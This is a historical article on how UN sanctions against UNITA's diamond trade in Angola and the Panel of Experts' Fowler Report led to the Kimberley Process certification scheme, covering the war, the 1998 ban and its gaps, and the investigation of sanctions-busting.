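# How UN sanctions on UNITA and the Fowler Report led to the Kimberley Process

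## Angola's civil war and the rough diamond trade in the 1990s

The Kimberley Process is an international arrangement for keeping conflict diamonds out of trade. Since January 2003, its member countries have traded rough (uncut and unpolished) diamonds only with one another and only in parcels that carry a government certificate. It defines conflict diamonds narrowly, as rough diamonds that rebel movements or their allies use to finance conflict aimed at undermining legitimate governments.

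UNITA, the National Union for the Total Independence of Angola, led by Jonas Savimbi, did more than any other rebel movement to bring about the Kimberley Process. In June 1998 the UN Security Council banned the purchase of UNITA's diamonds. In March 2000 the United Nations' *Report of the Panel of Experts on Violations of Security Council Sanctions* (2000) named people and governments who were breaking the ban. Most people call it the Fowler Report, after Robert Fowler, the Canadian ambassador who chaired the Council's sanctions committee on Angola. By then campaign groups were threatening the diamond industry's reputation, and governments, traders and campaigners began negotiating the Kimberley Process certificates.

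### The war and its two peace agreements

When Portugal left Angola in November 1975, rival nationalist movements were already fighting over the capital, Luanda. The MPLA (Popular Movement for the Liberation of Angola) held the city with the help of Soviet arms and Cuban troops, and set up a one-party socialist state. UNITA retreated to the bush and fought on until 1991, with support mainly from the Ovimbundu people of the south and centre. South Africa invaded more than once to support UNITA. The United States gave it covert aid, which Human Rights Watch puts at about US$250 million between 1986 and 1991.

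Both sides lost their patrons when the Cold War ended. Portugal hosted six rounds of talks, with American and Soviet observers, and in May 1991 the two sides signed the Bicesse Accords. They agreed to stop fighting, merge their armies into one force of 50,000, buy no new weapons and hold elections. The MPLA would run the state until the elections. The UN sent 576 people to monitor the accords.

More than 91 percent of Angola's registered voters turned out for the elections of 29 and 30 September 1992. President José Eduardo dos Santos of the MPLA won 49.6 percent of the presidential vote to Savimbi's 40.7 percent, and the MPLA beat UNITA in the legislature by 54 percent to 34. Because dos Santos fell just short of a majority, Angolan law required a runoff, but none took place. UNITA rejected the result, which foreign observers had judged "generally free and fair", remobilised its troops,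 and returned the country to war within a month. Human Rights Watch estimates that 300,000 people, 3 percent of the population, died in the next two years.

By late 1993 UNITA held more than 70 percent of the country. Government offensives cut that to about 40 percent over the following year, and on 20 November 1994 UNITA signed a second agreement, the Lusaka Protocol, which committed it to demobilise its soldiers and hand its territory back to the state. According to the US Congressional Research Service's *Angola*, the parties never fully carried out the protocol, and by late 1998 they were again fighting a full-scale civil war. The war ended only after government troops killed Savimbi in February 2002. Pearce (2004), writing for the Institute for Security Studies in South Africa, dates UNITA's end as a military force to the memorandum it signed with the army on 4 April 2002.

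With foreign patrons gone, each side had to fund itself. The government had offshore oil, and UNITA had diamonds. In November 1992, weeks after the election, UNITA occupied the Cuango valley in the north-east. It began producing diamonds in very large quantities only after that, according to a December 2000 report by the UN's Monitoring Mechanism, a team of five that the Security Council appointed to follow up the Fowler Report. (The findings are on Global Policy Forum's website.) Mining peaked in 1996, during the Lusaka peace, and UNITA began its major rearmament at the end of that year.

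### How a rough diamond travelled

Some diamonds sit in kimberlite, a rock that fills deep volcanic pipes. Companies mine it with heavy machinery at fenced sites, as they do in Botswana and Russia. Other diamonds are alluvial, meaning they lie in river beds and shallow gravel across wide areas, where people can dig for them with simple tools. Most of UNITA's diamond wealth came from alluvial deposits, and the stones were of good quality. Around three quarters of Angola's output was gem quality, an unusually high share.

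*Conflict Diamonds*, a World Bank working paper (Goreux 2001), divides a diamond's path from mine to shop into five stages: mining and first sale, sorting in a trading centre, cutting and polishing, jewellery making, and retail. The world's 1999 output of rough gem diamonds was worth US$7.3 billion at the mine, US$14 billion once polished and about US$56 billion as jewellery in the shops.

In government-held Angola, a digger, or *garimpeiro*, often in debt to the person who had supplied the tools, sold rough diamonds to a small middleman or travelling agent. The agent passed the stones to one of five licensed buyers, who exported them from Luanda with a certificate of origin, a government document stating that the parcel came from mines under government control and left the country with government approval. The Panel of Experts remarked that the agents, who worked on commission, had a financial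 reason not to worry about where the stones came from. A dealer in Antwerp sorted the parcel by size and quality and sold it to a polisher. Small, cheap stones probably went to a polisher in or near Bombay.

By early 1996 about 100,000 people were mining diamonds for UNITA, under an arrangement between Savimbi and President Mobutu of neighbouring Zaire, who let UNITA bring in the labour. A soldier controlled each group of workers and took half of the gravel for UNITA, then the better diamonds from the workers' half. UNITA sold some parcels of diamonds by tender to dealers who flew in, and used others to pay arms brokers.

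De Beers, the South African company that had dominated the diamond business since the 1930s, was the world's largest buyer of rough diamonds. Its marketing arm in London, the Central Selling Organisation (CSO), took stones from De Beers mines and from other producers under contract. De Beers said that the CSO sold about 80 percent of the world's rough production, while Goreux puts its share of purchases nearer 70 percent. About ten times a year, the CSO held a "sight", where fewer than 200 chosen dealers, called sightholders, each bought an allotted quota at a price De Beers had set.

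To hold that price, De Beers had to buy stones it did not control. It ran buying offices in Africa, Antwerp and Tel Aviv for these "outside goods", many of which were Angolan in the 1990s. The British campaign group Global Witness reviewed the company's annual reports for *A Rough Trade* (December 1998) and found De Beers boasting that it had bought some two thirds of the increased supply from Angola in 1992. De Beers kept buying in the years that followed, and for most of that time UNITA held much of Angola's diamond territory. These purchases did not break any UN rule before July 1998.

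Most rough diamonds also passed through Antwerp in Belgium, which made the city useful to anyone hoping to control the trade. The Fowler Report puts Antwerp's share of the world's rough trade at nearly 80 percent and its turnover at about US$5 billion a year. That share overlaps with the CSO's, since more than half of the sightholders lived in Antwerp and brought their stones there. The dollar figure is uncertain. The Monitoring Mechanism reports that Antwerp imported US$10 billion of rough in 1999, more than all the world's mines produced that year. This is probably because, as Goreux explains, a single stone could move between trading centres several times before a manufacturer bought it, and the carats that Belgium recorded as imports came to twice world production.

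Antwerp's trade body was the Diamond High Council (in Dutch the Hoge Raad voor Diamant, or HRD), whose stated job was to defend the interests of the Belgian diamond sector. It also housed the Diamond Office, which handled customs paperwork and checked each declared parcel on behalf of the economics ministry, so the industry's lobby did much of the state's inspection work. In 1995, ten experts handled some 312 parcels a day, or about thirty each. Dealers did not have to register with the HRD. The Panel reported roughly 3,500 registered traders, with an estimated 4,000 to 5,000 people in a "grey" market alongside them.

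### Why diamonds suited a rebel army

UNITA typically paid its arms brokers in parcels of rough diamonds valued at US$4 million to US$5 million. Angolan rough averaged about US$150 a carat (0.2 grams) in 1999, or US$750,000 a kilogram, and stones from UNITA's best areas fetched twice as much. At those prices, a parcel weighed roughly three to seven kilograms, and a courier could carry it onto a plane in a shoulder bag.

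UNITA also used diamonds as savings. When financial sanctions threatened its bank accounts, Savimbi ordered the money moved out of them, and the Panel found that UNITA kept most of its wealth as caches of rough stones, which he controlled personally. Governments could freeze the bank accounts they found, but they could do little about stones kept in the Angolan bush.

Parties with interests to protect disputed whether an expert could later tell where those stones came from. De Beers told Global Witness that a buyer in Tel Aviv or New York could not know the origin of a parcel; "they could be diamonds from the moon". Global Witness replied that Angolan rough is distinctive and that traders privately admitted they could often name the mine. Both were partly right. According to Goreux, gemologists can generally identify the source when they receive several parcels from the same area. They have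 great difficulty once stones from different places are mixed, and they cannot identify the source of a polished stone. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, likewise found diamonds virtually untraceable after mixing and polishing. Evidence of a stone's origin is therefore best at the mine and gets worse with every sale, so a check in Antwerp is less reliable than one at the mine.

### Origin and provenance

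In the 1990s, diamond trading centres mostly recorded a stone's provenance, meaning the country from which it was last shipped, rather than its origin, the country where it was mined.

A diamond that De Beers mined in Botswana and shipped to London through a tax-free zone at a Swiss airport would appear in British trade statistics as Swiss. Switzerland mines no diamonds, yet the Fowler Report found that two thirds of Britain's rough imports had come through it, and nine months later the Monitoring Mechanism wrote that almost all of them were recorded as originating there. De Beers used this route openly, for tax reasons. But the same kind of record-keeping could just as easily allow an Angolan diamond smuggled into Zambia to be recorded as Zambian.

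### What UNITA earned

The best-known estimate comes from Global Witness, which calculated that UNITA earned at least US$3.7 billion from diamonds between 1992 and 1998. This total consists of US$600 million a year from 1992 to 1994, US$320 million in 1995, a peak of US$700 million a year in 1996 and 1997, and US$200 million in 1998, after UNITA had given up its main mines. Global Witness took the 1998 figure from a newspaper and the others from country reports by the Economist Intelligence Unit, a business research firm, and it conceded that nobody could record the income precisely. The country reports are not entirely consistent. One from late 1996, which Global Witness also quotes, puts UNITA's earnings at about US$1.5 billion over much of the war since the election, whereas the yearly figures for 1992 to 1995 alone add up to US$2.1 billion.

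The Monitoring Mechanism's estimates provide a partial check. Using industry sources, it valued UNITA's output at US$800 million in 1996 and US$600 million in 1997, and called a total of about US$3 billion for 1993 to 1998 "not far-fetched". Global Witness's figures for the same six years total US$3.1 billion. The Mechanism gave its numbers some credence because De Beers had bought most of the stones and published what it spent on the open market. It added that UNITA did not receive all of the money, since foreign mining partners and diggers took shares. The US$3.7 billion is therefore safer as a rough value for the diamonds that came out of UNITA's territory than as the sum Savimbi had to spend, even though Global Witness called it a minimum. The same applies to the peak of US$700 million a year, which later works such as *The Kimberley Process at ten* (Grant 2012) repeat, citing Global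 Witness and others.

Estimates became less reliable after the ban because sellers had more reason to hide their trade. A CSO official valued UNITA's 1999 diamonds at US$150 million. *Savimbi dodges blocks on blood gems* (Stoddard 2000), a Reuters article, reported an Institute for Security Studies estimate of US$300 million, which a later UN panel treated as a minimum. The Monitoring Mechanism thought the CSO official's figure was almost certainly too low. That figure was based on the assumption that a larger supply would have appeared on the open market, but UNITA was selling directly to cutters. The industry also had a motive to keep the estimate low, since its main defence in 2000 was that conflict diamonds made up less than 4 percent of world production.

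### Sanctions and the main dates

The UN Security Council imposes sanctions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, and every member state is legally required to apply them. The Council has no police or customs service, so each government must enforce the sanctions at its own borders and against its own nationals, ships and aircraft.

The dates below come mostly from the Fowler Report and from Grant.

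- **September 1993:** The Security Council bans the sale of arms and fuel to UNITA.
- **November 1994:** The government and UNITA sign the Lusaka Protocol.
- **October 1997:** The Council restricts travel by senior UNITA officials and orders UNITA's offices abroad to close.
- **June 1998:** The Council bans imports of Angolan diamonds that lack a government certificate of origin, with effect from 1 July.
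- **December 1998:** Global Witness publishes *A Rough Trade* as Angola returns to full-scale war.
- **May 1999:** The Council sets up the Panel of Experts.
- **March 2000:** The Council receives the Fowler Report.
- **April 2000:** The Council tightens the sanctions and creates the Monitoring Mechanism.
- **May 2000:** Governments, companies and campaign groups meet in Kimberley, South Africa.
- **December 2000:** The UN General Assembly backs the Kimberley talks.
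- **February to April 2002:** Savimbi dies and the war ends.
- **January 2003:** The Kimberley Process Certification Scheme takes effect.

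## Banning UNITA's diamonds: the Security Council measures of 1998

The Security Council imposed three packages of sanctions on UNITA over five years, the last of which included the diamond ban. Each time, the Council told UNITA what it had to do, set a deadline, and acted once the deadline, sometimes extended, had passed. Its members said repeatedly that they wanted to push UNITA back into the peace agreements, not to punish it.

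### Arms, fuel and travel, 1993 to 1997

The Security Council adopted Resolution 864 on 15 September 1993, while peace talks were suspended and UNITA was still trying to seize territory. The Council demanded that UNITA accept the results of the 1992 elections, stop fighting, and withdraw from the territory it had occupied since the war resumed. UNITA had ten days to establish a ceasefire. It did not, and an embargo on arms and fuel took effect on 25 September. According to *Embargo imposed against territory not controlled by government*, a news item from the time, the UN had never before imposed sanctions on a faction opposed to a state.

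The Council could not sanction UNITA by embargoing all of Angola, because that would also have cut off the elected government, which it wanted to support. It therefore told all states to stop selling or supplying arms and fuel to Angolan territory except through points of entry listed by the Angolan government. The Council used much the same method for aircraft in 1997 and for diamonds in 1998. Each time, the Angolan government decided what was legitimate, and other states checked against its list or its paperwork.

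In Resolution 864, the Council also threatened trade and travel restrictions if UNITA did not agree to a ceasefire by 1 November 1993. It did not act on this threat for nearly four years, during which the two sides signed the Lusaka Protocol.

By August 1997, the Council was complaining that UNITA was not carrying out the protocol. In Security Council resolution 1127 (1997), it demanded that UNITA disarm all its forces and give a full count of them, including Savimbi's bodyguards and the "mining police". UNITA also had to turn its radio station, Vorgan, into a non-partisan broadcaster and let the state administration return throughout the country. If it did not comply, states would have to refuse entry to senior UNITA officials and their adult relatives, close UNITA's offices, and turn away any aircraft flying to or from a place in Angola that was not on the government's list. The flight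 ban also mattered to the diamond trade because both buyers and weapons reached UNITA by air.

These measures were due to start on 30 September, but the day before, the Council gave UNITA another month. At the October meeting, the Angolan representative said that UNITA still had about 35,000 heavily armed men (United Nations press release, 1997). UNITA also still held Andulo and Bailundo, its strongholds in the central highlands. The British representative warned the Council not to let last-minute gestures sway it again. The measures took effect on 30 October.

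### The resolution of June 1998

In the Council's debate on 12 June 1998, Portugal's representative said that UNITA had missed five more deadlines in the first half of the year, some of which it had proposed itself. Kenya's representative said that the broken promises had left the Council in a weak position (UN, *Council to Impose Measures Against UNITA, Effective 25 June, Unless It Cooperates*, 1998).

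That evening the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1173 (1998). The Council repeated its demands that UNITA disarm and stop attacking UN staff. To avoid the new sanctions, however, UNITA only had to cooperate fully by 23 June in extending state administration to the rest of the country, in particular to the towns of Andulo, Bailundo, Mungo and Nharea.

If UNITA refused, states would have to freeze the funds of the movement and its senior officials, avoid official contact with its leaders in the areas they held, and block imports of uncertified Angolan diamonds. Once the sanctions committee had issued guidelines, they would also have to stop sales of mining equipment, vehicles and transport services to those areas. Resolution 1127 of 1997 contains no asset freeze, although the introduction to the Fowler Report dates the freeze to that year.

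The new sanctions were due to start on 25 June. On 24 June, the Council adopted Resolution 1176 (1998), which moved the date to 1 July. Sweden's representative hoped that the delay would encourage UNITA to comply, but it also gave UNITA more time to empty its bank accounts. UNITA did not give up its strongholds, and Andulo fell only after a battle in October 1999.

### What the diamond clause required

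The diamond ban takes up one sub-paragraph of the resolution, 12(b), which required all states to prohibit "the direct or indirect import from Angola to their territory" of diamonds "not controlled through the Certificate of Origin regime" of the Angolan government. The resolution refers to that government as the Government of Unity and National Reconciliation, the coalition formed after the Lusaka Protocol, in which UNITA members also held posts.

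The clause does not mention UNITA. The Panel of Experts later summarised it as a ban on buying diamonds from areas that UNITA controlled, but customs officers only had to check whether an Angolan parcel had a certificate, not who had mined the stones. This made the rule simple to apply, but a UNITA diamond could pass as legal if someone obtained a certificate for it.

The Council banned importing the diamonds, which is narrower than banning their purchase. In the same resolution, it told states to stop their nationals, wherever they were, and their ships and aircraft from supplying mining equipment to UNITA's areas, but the diamond clause has no such wording. Under a literal reading, a Belgian dealer who bought stones at Andulo did not break the diamond ban until he carried them into another country. Every country on his route then had a duty to stop him, so the gap mattered most where a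 government was willing to let him in.

The words "direct or indirect" extended the ban to stones that had passed through other countries. An Angolan diamond without an Angolan certificate was illegal in Antwerp whether it arrived from Zambia or directly from Luanda. The clause also covered "all diamonds", even polished ones, which could not be traced.

The Security Council's resolution did not include a model certificate, a list of officials entitled to sign one, or a standard for how Angola should establish where a stone came from. States had to fill in the details. The Council of the European Union did so in a regulation that prohibits diamonds "originating in or coming from Angola", which covers both origin and provenance, unless a certificate accompanies them. The resolution required diamonds to be "controlled through" the certificate regime, but the regulation required only that they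 be "accompanied by" a certificate, so having the document was enough. *How Unita Beats UN Gems Embargo* (Misser, 1999) dates the European measure to 28 July 1998, four weeks after the UN ban began.

### Why certified diamonds stayed legal

The UN's summary of the June debate records no explanation of why the Council exempted certified stones, but the likely reasons are fairly clear. Most speakers blamed UNITA for the crisis, and several commended the Angolan government, some for its restraint and others for keeping its commitments. Costa Rica's representative said the measures were aimed precisely at UNITA's direct interests. A ban on every Angolan diamond would have taken income from the government while the Council was trying to help it extend its authority, and would have hurt the companies mining in government territory.

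The exemption probably also gave the Angolan government a reason to cooperate, since official buyers could gain any trade that UNITA lost. Other diamond-producing countries had an interest in a narrow ban. In his *Letter dated 4 June 1999 from the Chairman of the Security Council Committee*, Fowler warned against "collateral damage" to the legitimate trade, which was important to Botswana and Namibia.

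A total ban would have removed one way to cheat, because there would have been no certificates to forge or obtain by fraud. It would have done little to stop smuggling through third countries, since an Angolan parcel declared as Zambian would have passed customs just as easily. The added risk from the exemption was inside Angola, where UNITA's stones could enter the official trade.

The Council was therefore wrong to assume that the government could tell its own diamonds from UNITA's. The Panel found that virtually anyone in Angola could legally own, buy or sell diamonds. By the time the travelling agents had delivered their stones to Luanda, nobody could say which ones came from UNITA's areas, "even if such a question had been asked". The Panel had no doubt that some stones from those areas, on which UNITA had already taken its cut, left the country through official channels. Savimbi apparently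 preferred to sell elsewhere, so this was probably not his main outlet. Still, a certificate showed that a parcel had passed through Luanda, but not reliably where the stones had been mined.

The document was also hard to check. Belgium asked the Angolan government for a list of the officials who could sign certificates. According to Misser, it had received no reply by the time Global Witness published *A Rough Trade* in December 1998, five months into the ban. Belgian inspectors therefore had no official list to compare signatures with. Misser also doubted that every Angolan general wanted a more transparent trade, since some had links to foreign diamond companies.

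When Fowler visited Angola in May 1999, officials and the managers of Endiama, the state diamond company, told him they would redesign the certificate. By March 2000 the government was introducing standard certificates that were harder to forge and easier to verify.

### Where the ban could not reach

The ban required certificates only for Angolan diamonds, which was probably its worst fault. A courier could take UNITA's stones to Zambia and then declare them in Antwerp as Zambian. This was illegal, because the ban covered indirect imports from Angola, but the Belgian official would see papers for a Zambian parcel, which needed no Angolan certificate. To stop the import, the official had to suspect that the papers were false and then show that the stones were Angolan. Trading centres recorded only provenance, so there was often no earlier document to contradict the courier. The Panel even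 found countries with no diamond production that exported rough stones as their own.

Old stock made this harder still. An Israeli trade magazine that Misser cites pointed out that nobody could distinguish Angolan stones stocked before the embargo from Endiama's current production. A dealer with uncertified Angolan stones could say he had imported them before July 1998, and an inspector would have had trouble proving otherwise.

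Enforcement depended on national law, because in many countries a prosecutor cannot charge a trader until the government has turned a Council decision into domestic law. Almost a year after the ban began, Fowler found that several southern African states had not yet done so. The Council had not pressed them hard. In Resolution 864, it "decides" that states shall stop arms sales but only "calls upon" them to prosecute offenders, and in 1998 it repeated that call without specifying any penalties. Misser also expected strict enforcement in Antwerp or Tel Aviv alone to divert the stones to Hong Kong or elsewhere.

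The Council had not given anyone the job of investigating violations either. Its sanctions committee, created in 1993, consisted of representatives of all fifteen Council members. They could read governments' reports, ask for more information, consider violations that states reported, and recommend a response. For the 1998 measures, states had until 15 July to report what they had done, and the committee had until 31 July to report to the Council. The committee had help from the UN Secretariat but no investigators of its own, so it relied on governments to report violations, and a government that was helping UNITA was unlikely to report itself.

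### Fowler's work in 1999

Fowler's committee began several new initiatives in January 1999, weeks after full-scale war resumed. In February the Council endorsed a proposal for expert studies to trace UNITA's arms, oil, diamonds and money. On 7 May it unanimously adopted Resolution 1237, which created expert panels to carry out the studies. The United Nations' *Security Council Decides to Establish Expert Panels to Investigate Reported Violations* (1999) describes the committee's plan for one panel on UNITA's revenue, funding and fuel, and a second on arms.

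The draft resolution (UN Security Council, 1999) required the panels to collect information on sanctions violations, identify the parties "aiding and abetting" them, and recommend how to stop the violations. The panels had to produce a final report within six months of their formation.

Between 10 and 27 May, Fowler visited Angola, Botswana, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Namibia, South Africa, Zambia and Zimbabwe. He met three heads of state, the foreign ministers of all seven countries, and the chairman of De Beers. He went to remind governments of their obligations, ask for information, and find out what would make the sanctions work better. He wrote that he had neither the mandate, the competence nor the time to investigate particular allegations. Most of the people he met thought that outsiders could make UNITA less able to fight by reducing its diamond income and making its fuel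 and weapons more expensive, but none thought that outsiders could block its trade entirely.

His report of 4 June 1999 contains fourteen recommendations. He asked the UN to study whether it could post customs monitors in places such as Ouagadougou, Kigali, Kyiv and several Zambian towns. He also asked for air surveillance of UNITA's supply flights, and for governments with large intelligence services to share what they knew. He recommended that states make breaking the sanctions a crime under their own laws, using model legislation from the UN.

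Two of the recommendations dealt with the diamond trade. Fowler wanted the panels to consider placing expert monitors at the major diamond exchanges to identify and confiscate UNITA's stones, which would work only if experts could recognise them. The Mail & Guardian reported that De Beers had confirmed they could, contrary to what the company had told Global Witness.

Fowler also asked mining companies, licensed buyers and diamond exchanges to name senior people to work with his committee on practical controls. He suggested, for example, that every diamond-producing country should issue a standard certificate of origin, and that countries with major exchanges should be able to seize any parcel that arrived without a valid one. This addressed the fault in the 1998 ban, because a courier could no longer avoid the certificate rule by calling UNITA's stones Zambian if Zambian stones needed a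 certificate too. The Kimberley Process adopted a broadly similar system three and a half years later, although corrupt or careless officials could still certify the wrong stones.

In July, Fowler travelled to Europe and attended a meeting of African ministers in Algiers. He also held talks at Interpol's headquarters in Lyon. Inter Press Service reported that he wanted Interpol to form a working group on Angolan sanctions-busting and wanted southern African states to share information on violations. His second report brought the total number of his recommendations to nineteen. He presented it on 29 July in an open Council meeting, a format that the United Nations' *Daily Press Briefing of Office of Spokesman for Secretary-General* (1999) called "unusual".

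He also met the International Diamond Manufacturers Association that month, and Fowler (1999) later told the Council that his representative had held a follow-up meeting with it in Antwerp in November.

The European Union (1999) supported the June recommendations. Global Witness welcomed many of them but complained that the July report seemed to put the burden on African states, when the panels should be looking at the markets that bought UNITA's diamonds and the businesses that sold it weapons.

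The experts first met in New York on 26 August 1999. Under the draft of Resolution 1237, Fowler should have delivered their interim report by 31 July.

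## Investigating the violations: the Fowler Report's methods and findings

Anders Möllander, a Swedish diplomat, chaired the Panel of Experts that conducted the investigation behind the Fowler Report, though many accounts credit Robert Fowler with leading it. Fowler said at a press briefing on 15 March 2000 that he had played no role in writing the report, according to the United Nations (2000) summary. The report probably became known by his name because it opens with his covering letter, which he wrote as chairman of the sanctions committee to send the report to the Security Council.

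Fowler was still closely involved. The Panel worked under his "overall supervision", according to Global Policy Forum's *UN Panel of Experts on Angola Sanctions*, and he helped question its most important witnesses. He had also recruited its chairman, Möllander. In *UN Angola Sanctions*, Möllander (2009) recalls that Sweden had proposed him as an ordinary member because he had been its ambassador in Luanda from 1992 to 1995. Fowler then met him in Brussels and asked him to chair the Panel.

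### Ten investigators and six months

At their first meeting the ten experts merged the two panels that the Council had planned, because the subjects overlapped so much. Colonel Otisitswe Tiroyamodimo of Botswana became vice-chairman. Stanlake Samkange of Zimbabwe, a lawyer who had worked for the former UN Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali, was the rapporteur, or drafter. Gilbert Barthe of Switzerland and Melvin Holt of the United States were customs specialists. Bennie Lombard of South Africa covered small arms, Hannes McKay of Namibia covered diamonds, Olivier Vallée of France covered finance, and Oleg Ivanov of Russia covered travel and UNITA's offices abroad. Jinping Cheng of China, the tenth member, probably covered petroleum.

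Every permanent member of the Security Council except Britain had a national on the Panel. The Panel's ten members reached a consensus, which probably made their findings harder to dismiss.

Panel members visited nearly 30 countries in small groups. They interviewed officials, police, diamond companies, campaigners and journalists, and left questionnaires behind. Möllander also used publicity to get answers. When officials in one country told him that their diamond exchange was too well run to need a visit, he said he would have to state in a public report that they had refused him access. The Panel visited the exchange the next day.

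Intelligence services gave much less help. Möllander found it useless to ask them what they knew, but a detailed question, such as who was flying in and out of a particular airport, might get an answer. Some governments briefed Fowler on condition that he did not reveal the source to the Panel. He could use this information only to point the experts in a promising direction or to back up something they had already heard.

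Human Rights Watch (2000), which followed the Panel's work closely, welcomed the report but listed many faults in the experts' methods. The UN had provided US$1 million and donors had pledged up to US$900,000 more, yet the Panel had no central office and lost up to two months to poor logistics. It did not take up Interpol's offer of an analyst, and it never visited the Democratic Republic of the Congo, although it reported that UNITA troops were fighting there. Its members also did not record the serial numbers of weapons they saw in Angola. Those numbers might have helped the Panel explain exactly how the manufacturing and exporting countries had come to release the arms. Fowler admitted to the Council that the Panel could not do so, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *4113th Meeting* (2000).

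### The defectors

The Panel found its best witnesses late in its investigation, and partly by luck. When government troops captured Andulo in October 1999, several officers who knew how UNITA bought its supplies changed sides. In January 2000, Fowler, Tiroyamodimo and Samkange flew to Angola and videotaped interviews with former UNITA insiders.

The team interviewed General Jacinto Bandua, who had been responsible for buying UNITA's arms and fuel from January 1996 to December 1998. It also interviewed Colonel Alcides Lucas Kangunga, known as Kallias, who had represented the movement in Togo and later served as its deputy representative in Zaire, and his brother Aristides, who had placed Savimbi's satellite calls to foreign leaders. Other interviewees included Lieutenant Colonel José Antonio Gil, who had run the control tower at Andulo and knew which aircraft had landed there, and Araujo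 Sakaita, one of Savimbi's sons.

The interviews took place at the former headquarters of the UN mission in Luanda, with no Angolan officials in the room. The team had told the government in advance about only two of the people it wanted to see. All the witnesses said they were speaking freely, but the officers had since joined the Angolan army at their old UNITA ranks, so they had a reason to give accounts that suited their new employer. The Panel could also have made better use of the interviews. Human Rights Watch complained that nobody had arranged for a full transcript of the fifteen hours of footage, even though it had become a key source for the report.

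### The rule of proof

The Fowler Report states that the Panel would use a claim only if more than one trusted source had confirmed it. Before naming a political leader, the Panel required direct evidence confirmed by at least two other credible sources. For claims that heads of state had been paid in diamonds, it also wanted first-hand testimony, for example from someone who had handed over the stones. It applied a comparable standard to other people outside UNITA.

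Unlike a court, the Panel did not let the accused question the witnesses, so Samkange was exaggerating when he told journalists that the evidence was stronger than a court would normally require. Fowler had brought a video of the evidence to the Council but decided not to show it.

The sources were also less independent of one another than their number suggests. Bandua and Kallias both described giving diamonds to the president of Togo, but both had worked for Savimbi and then defected to the government. Samkange said that the Panel had investigated for four and a half months before it met the defectors, and that it used them only to confirm what it had learned elsewhere. That may be true of the Panel's findings in general, but the only witnesses it identified for the payments to presidents were defectors.

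Some claims in the report do not meet the standard at all. The Panel repeated an account that UNITA had hidden military equipment in Congo-Brazzaville to keep it from UN monitors, and an allegation that Bulgarian ammunition had reached UNITA under false papers. It said it could not confirm either, so a careful reader can discount both.

It made a more serious mistake, despite its rule, when it publicly accused Ronnie De Decker of being the arms dealer "Watson", the South African broker who supplied much of UNITA's equipment in 1993 and 1994. Nine months later, the UN Security Council's *Final Report of the Monitoring Mechanism on Angola Sanctions* (2000) corrected this. The follow-up team had shown Bandua photographs of several men. He had earlier described Watson as a De Decker brother, but he did not recognise De Decker and without hesitation picked out Fred Rindel, a former officer in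 the South African Defence Force. Rindel admitted doing business with UNITA but denied dealing in arms.

### One arms deal from order to resale

UNITA ordered its weapons through brokers rather than directly from arms-producing countries. The brokers found the weapons, arranged the flights and often supplied instructors and spare parts. The main broker from about 1995 was Imad Kabir, a Lebanese arms merchant whom President Mobutu of Zaire had introduced to Savimbi.

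Kabir needed end-user certificates, which UNITA could not issue because they must come from a government. Each certificate states that the government will be the final user of a consignment of arms, and exporting countries ask for one so that they know where their weapons are going. Savimbi got certificates from friendly presidents in return for diamonds and cash. He passed the certificates to Marcelo Moises Dachala, known as Karriça, who handled UNITA's buying and diamond selling abroad, and Karriça gave them to Kabir. On paper, a Bulgarian company was then selling to Zaire or Togo. The certificates were easy to imitate. Those the Monitoring Mechanism examined from Togo and Burkina Faso were ordinary letters on official paper, with a seal, a coat of arms and a signature but no other security features.

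UNITA paid in parcels of rough diamonds, usually worth US$4 million to US$5 million each. The broker and UNITA each brought a diamond expert, and the two sides bargained over the number and quality of the stones until they agreed on a price. Watson's expert was Joe De Decker, a former De Beers sightholder, and the two typically flew to Andulo together in a Learjet. Sometimes Watson took the parcel to Antwerp and came back with a lower offer, claiming that this was all he could get there.

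Both sides needed a safe place to meet, so arms deals often took place at Andulo, where UNITA controlled the airfield. For other deals, UNITA usually carried the diamonds abroad and exchanged them for cash. One of its favourite places for this was Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso. Savimbi would telephone President Blaise Compaoré to say a delegation was coming. Someone from the president's office would meet Karriça on arrival and give him an escort, which kept customs officers away from the diamonds and protected him from robbery until he returned to Andulo.

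The weapons came by air, and after unloading at Andulo most crews got just enough fuel to reach a refuelling stop, usually Libreville in Gabon, before flying home to Eastern Europe. Bulgarian officials later gave the Monitoring Mechanism details of 38 flights from Burgas airport in 1997 and 1998. The flights carried about US$14 million worth of arms sold on Togolese certificates, including 20,000 mortar bombs, 6,300 anti-tank rockets and 100 anti-aircraft missiles. Most headed for east and central Africa, with destinations in the Congo or Tanzania, although the buyer on paper was Togo. The main carrier was Air Cess, owned by the Russian businessman Victor Bout. At the values the Panel reported, three or four parcels of diamonds would have paid for all of these arms, not counting the broker's and airline's charges.

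The broker still had to sell the diamonds, and Antwerp was the obvious place to do it. A dealer there could hide their origin by selling them to a polisher or mixing them into a parcel he had declared to customs. Before the ban, sellers had little need for secrecy. The De Decker brothers had openly admitted selling UNITA's stones to De Beers buying offices in Antwerp and Tel Aviv. By late 2000 the trade was more discreet. The Monitoring Mechanism described small traders who bought UNITA's diamonds for a larger cutter and moved them through tax havens to conceal their origin.

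### Three conditions for selling UNITA's diamonds

The Panel concluded that UNITA could sell its diamonds because it had access to rough stones, it had protected places to trade them, and dealers could then easily resell them in the main markets, especially Antwerp.

By early 2000 the Angolan army had weakened UNITA by taking some of its mines and its base at Andulo. But UNITA still had large stockpiles, so it could keep selling diamonds even if it mined no more. It could also look for another friendly government whenever one shut it out. The Panel aimed nearly all of its diamond recommendations at the markets, where officials and traders outside Africa could do the most.

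### Governments that helped UNITA

The Panel found that several African leaders had knowingly helped UNITA, though it did not accuse all of them of the same thing.

**Zaire.** President Mobutu, who ruled until May 1997, gave UNITA end-user certificates and let it store weapons near Kinshasa and at Gbadolite, in the north of the country. Planes arrived mostly at night, and workers bagged the cargo to look like food or clothing. More than one witness told the Panel first-hand that Savimbi had paid Mobutu in diamonds and cash. Mobutu's help broke the embargo on arms and fuel, but not the diamond ban, which the Council adopted a year after he fell from power.

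President Gnassingbé Eyadéma of Togo agreed to help UNITA in late 1993, and Kallias said he gave him a "passport sized" packet of diamonds as thanks. According to Kallias, Togo kept a share of the military equipment it imported for UNITA, normally 20 percent, in weapons or in cash. Bandua said he also gave Eyadéma diamonds, in private meetings after the rest of the delegation had left the room. The Panel also found that Eyadéma had held US$5 million in cash for Savimbi to keep it out of reach of the financial sanctions. His government had issued passports to UNITA officials and sheltered members of Savimbi's family. But in October 1998 Savimbi refused to pay what Eyadéma asked, and Eyadéma held back a missile system that had arrived in Togo for UNITA.

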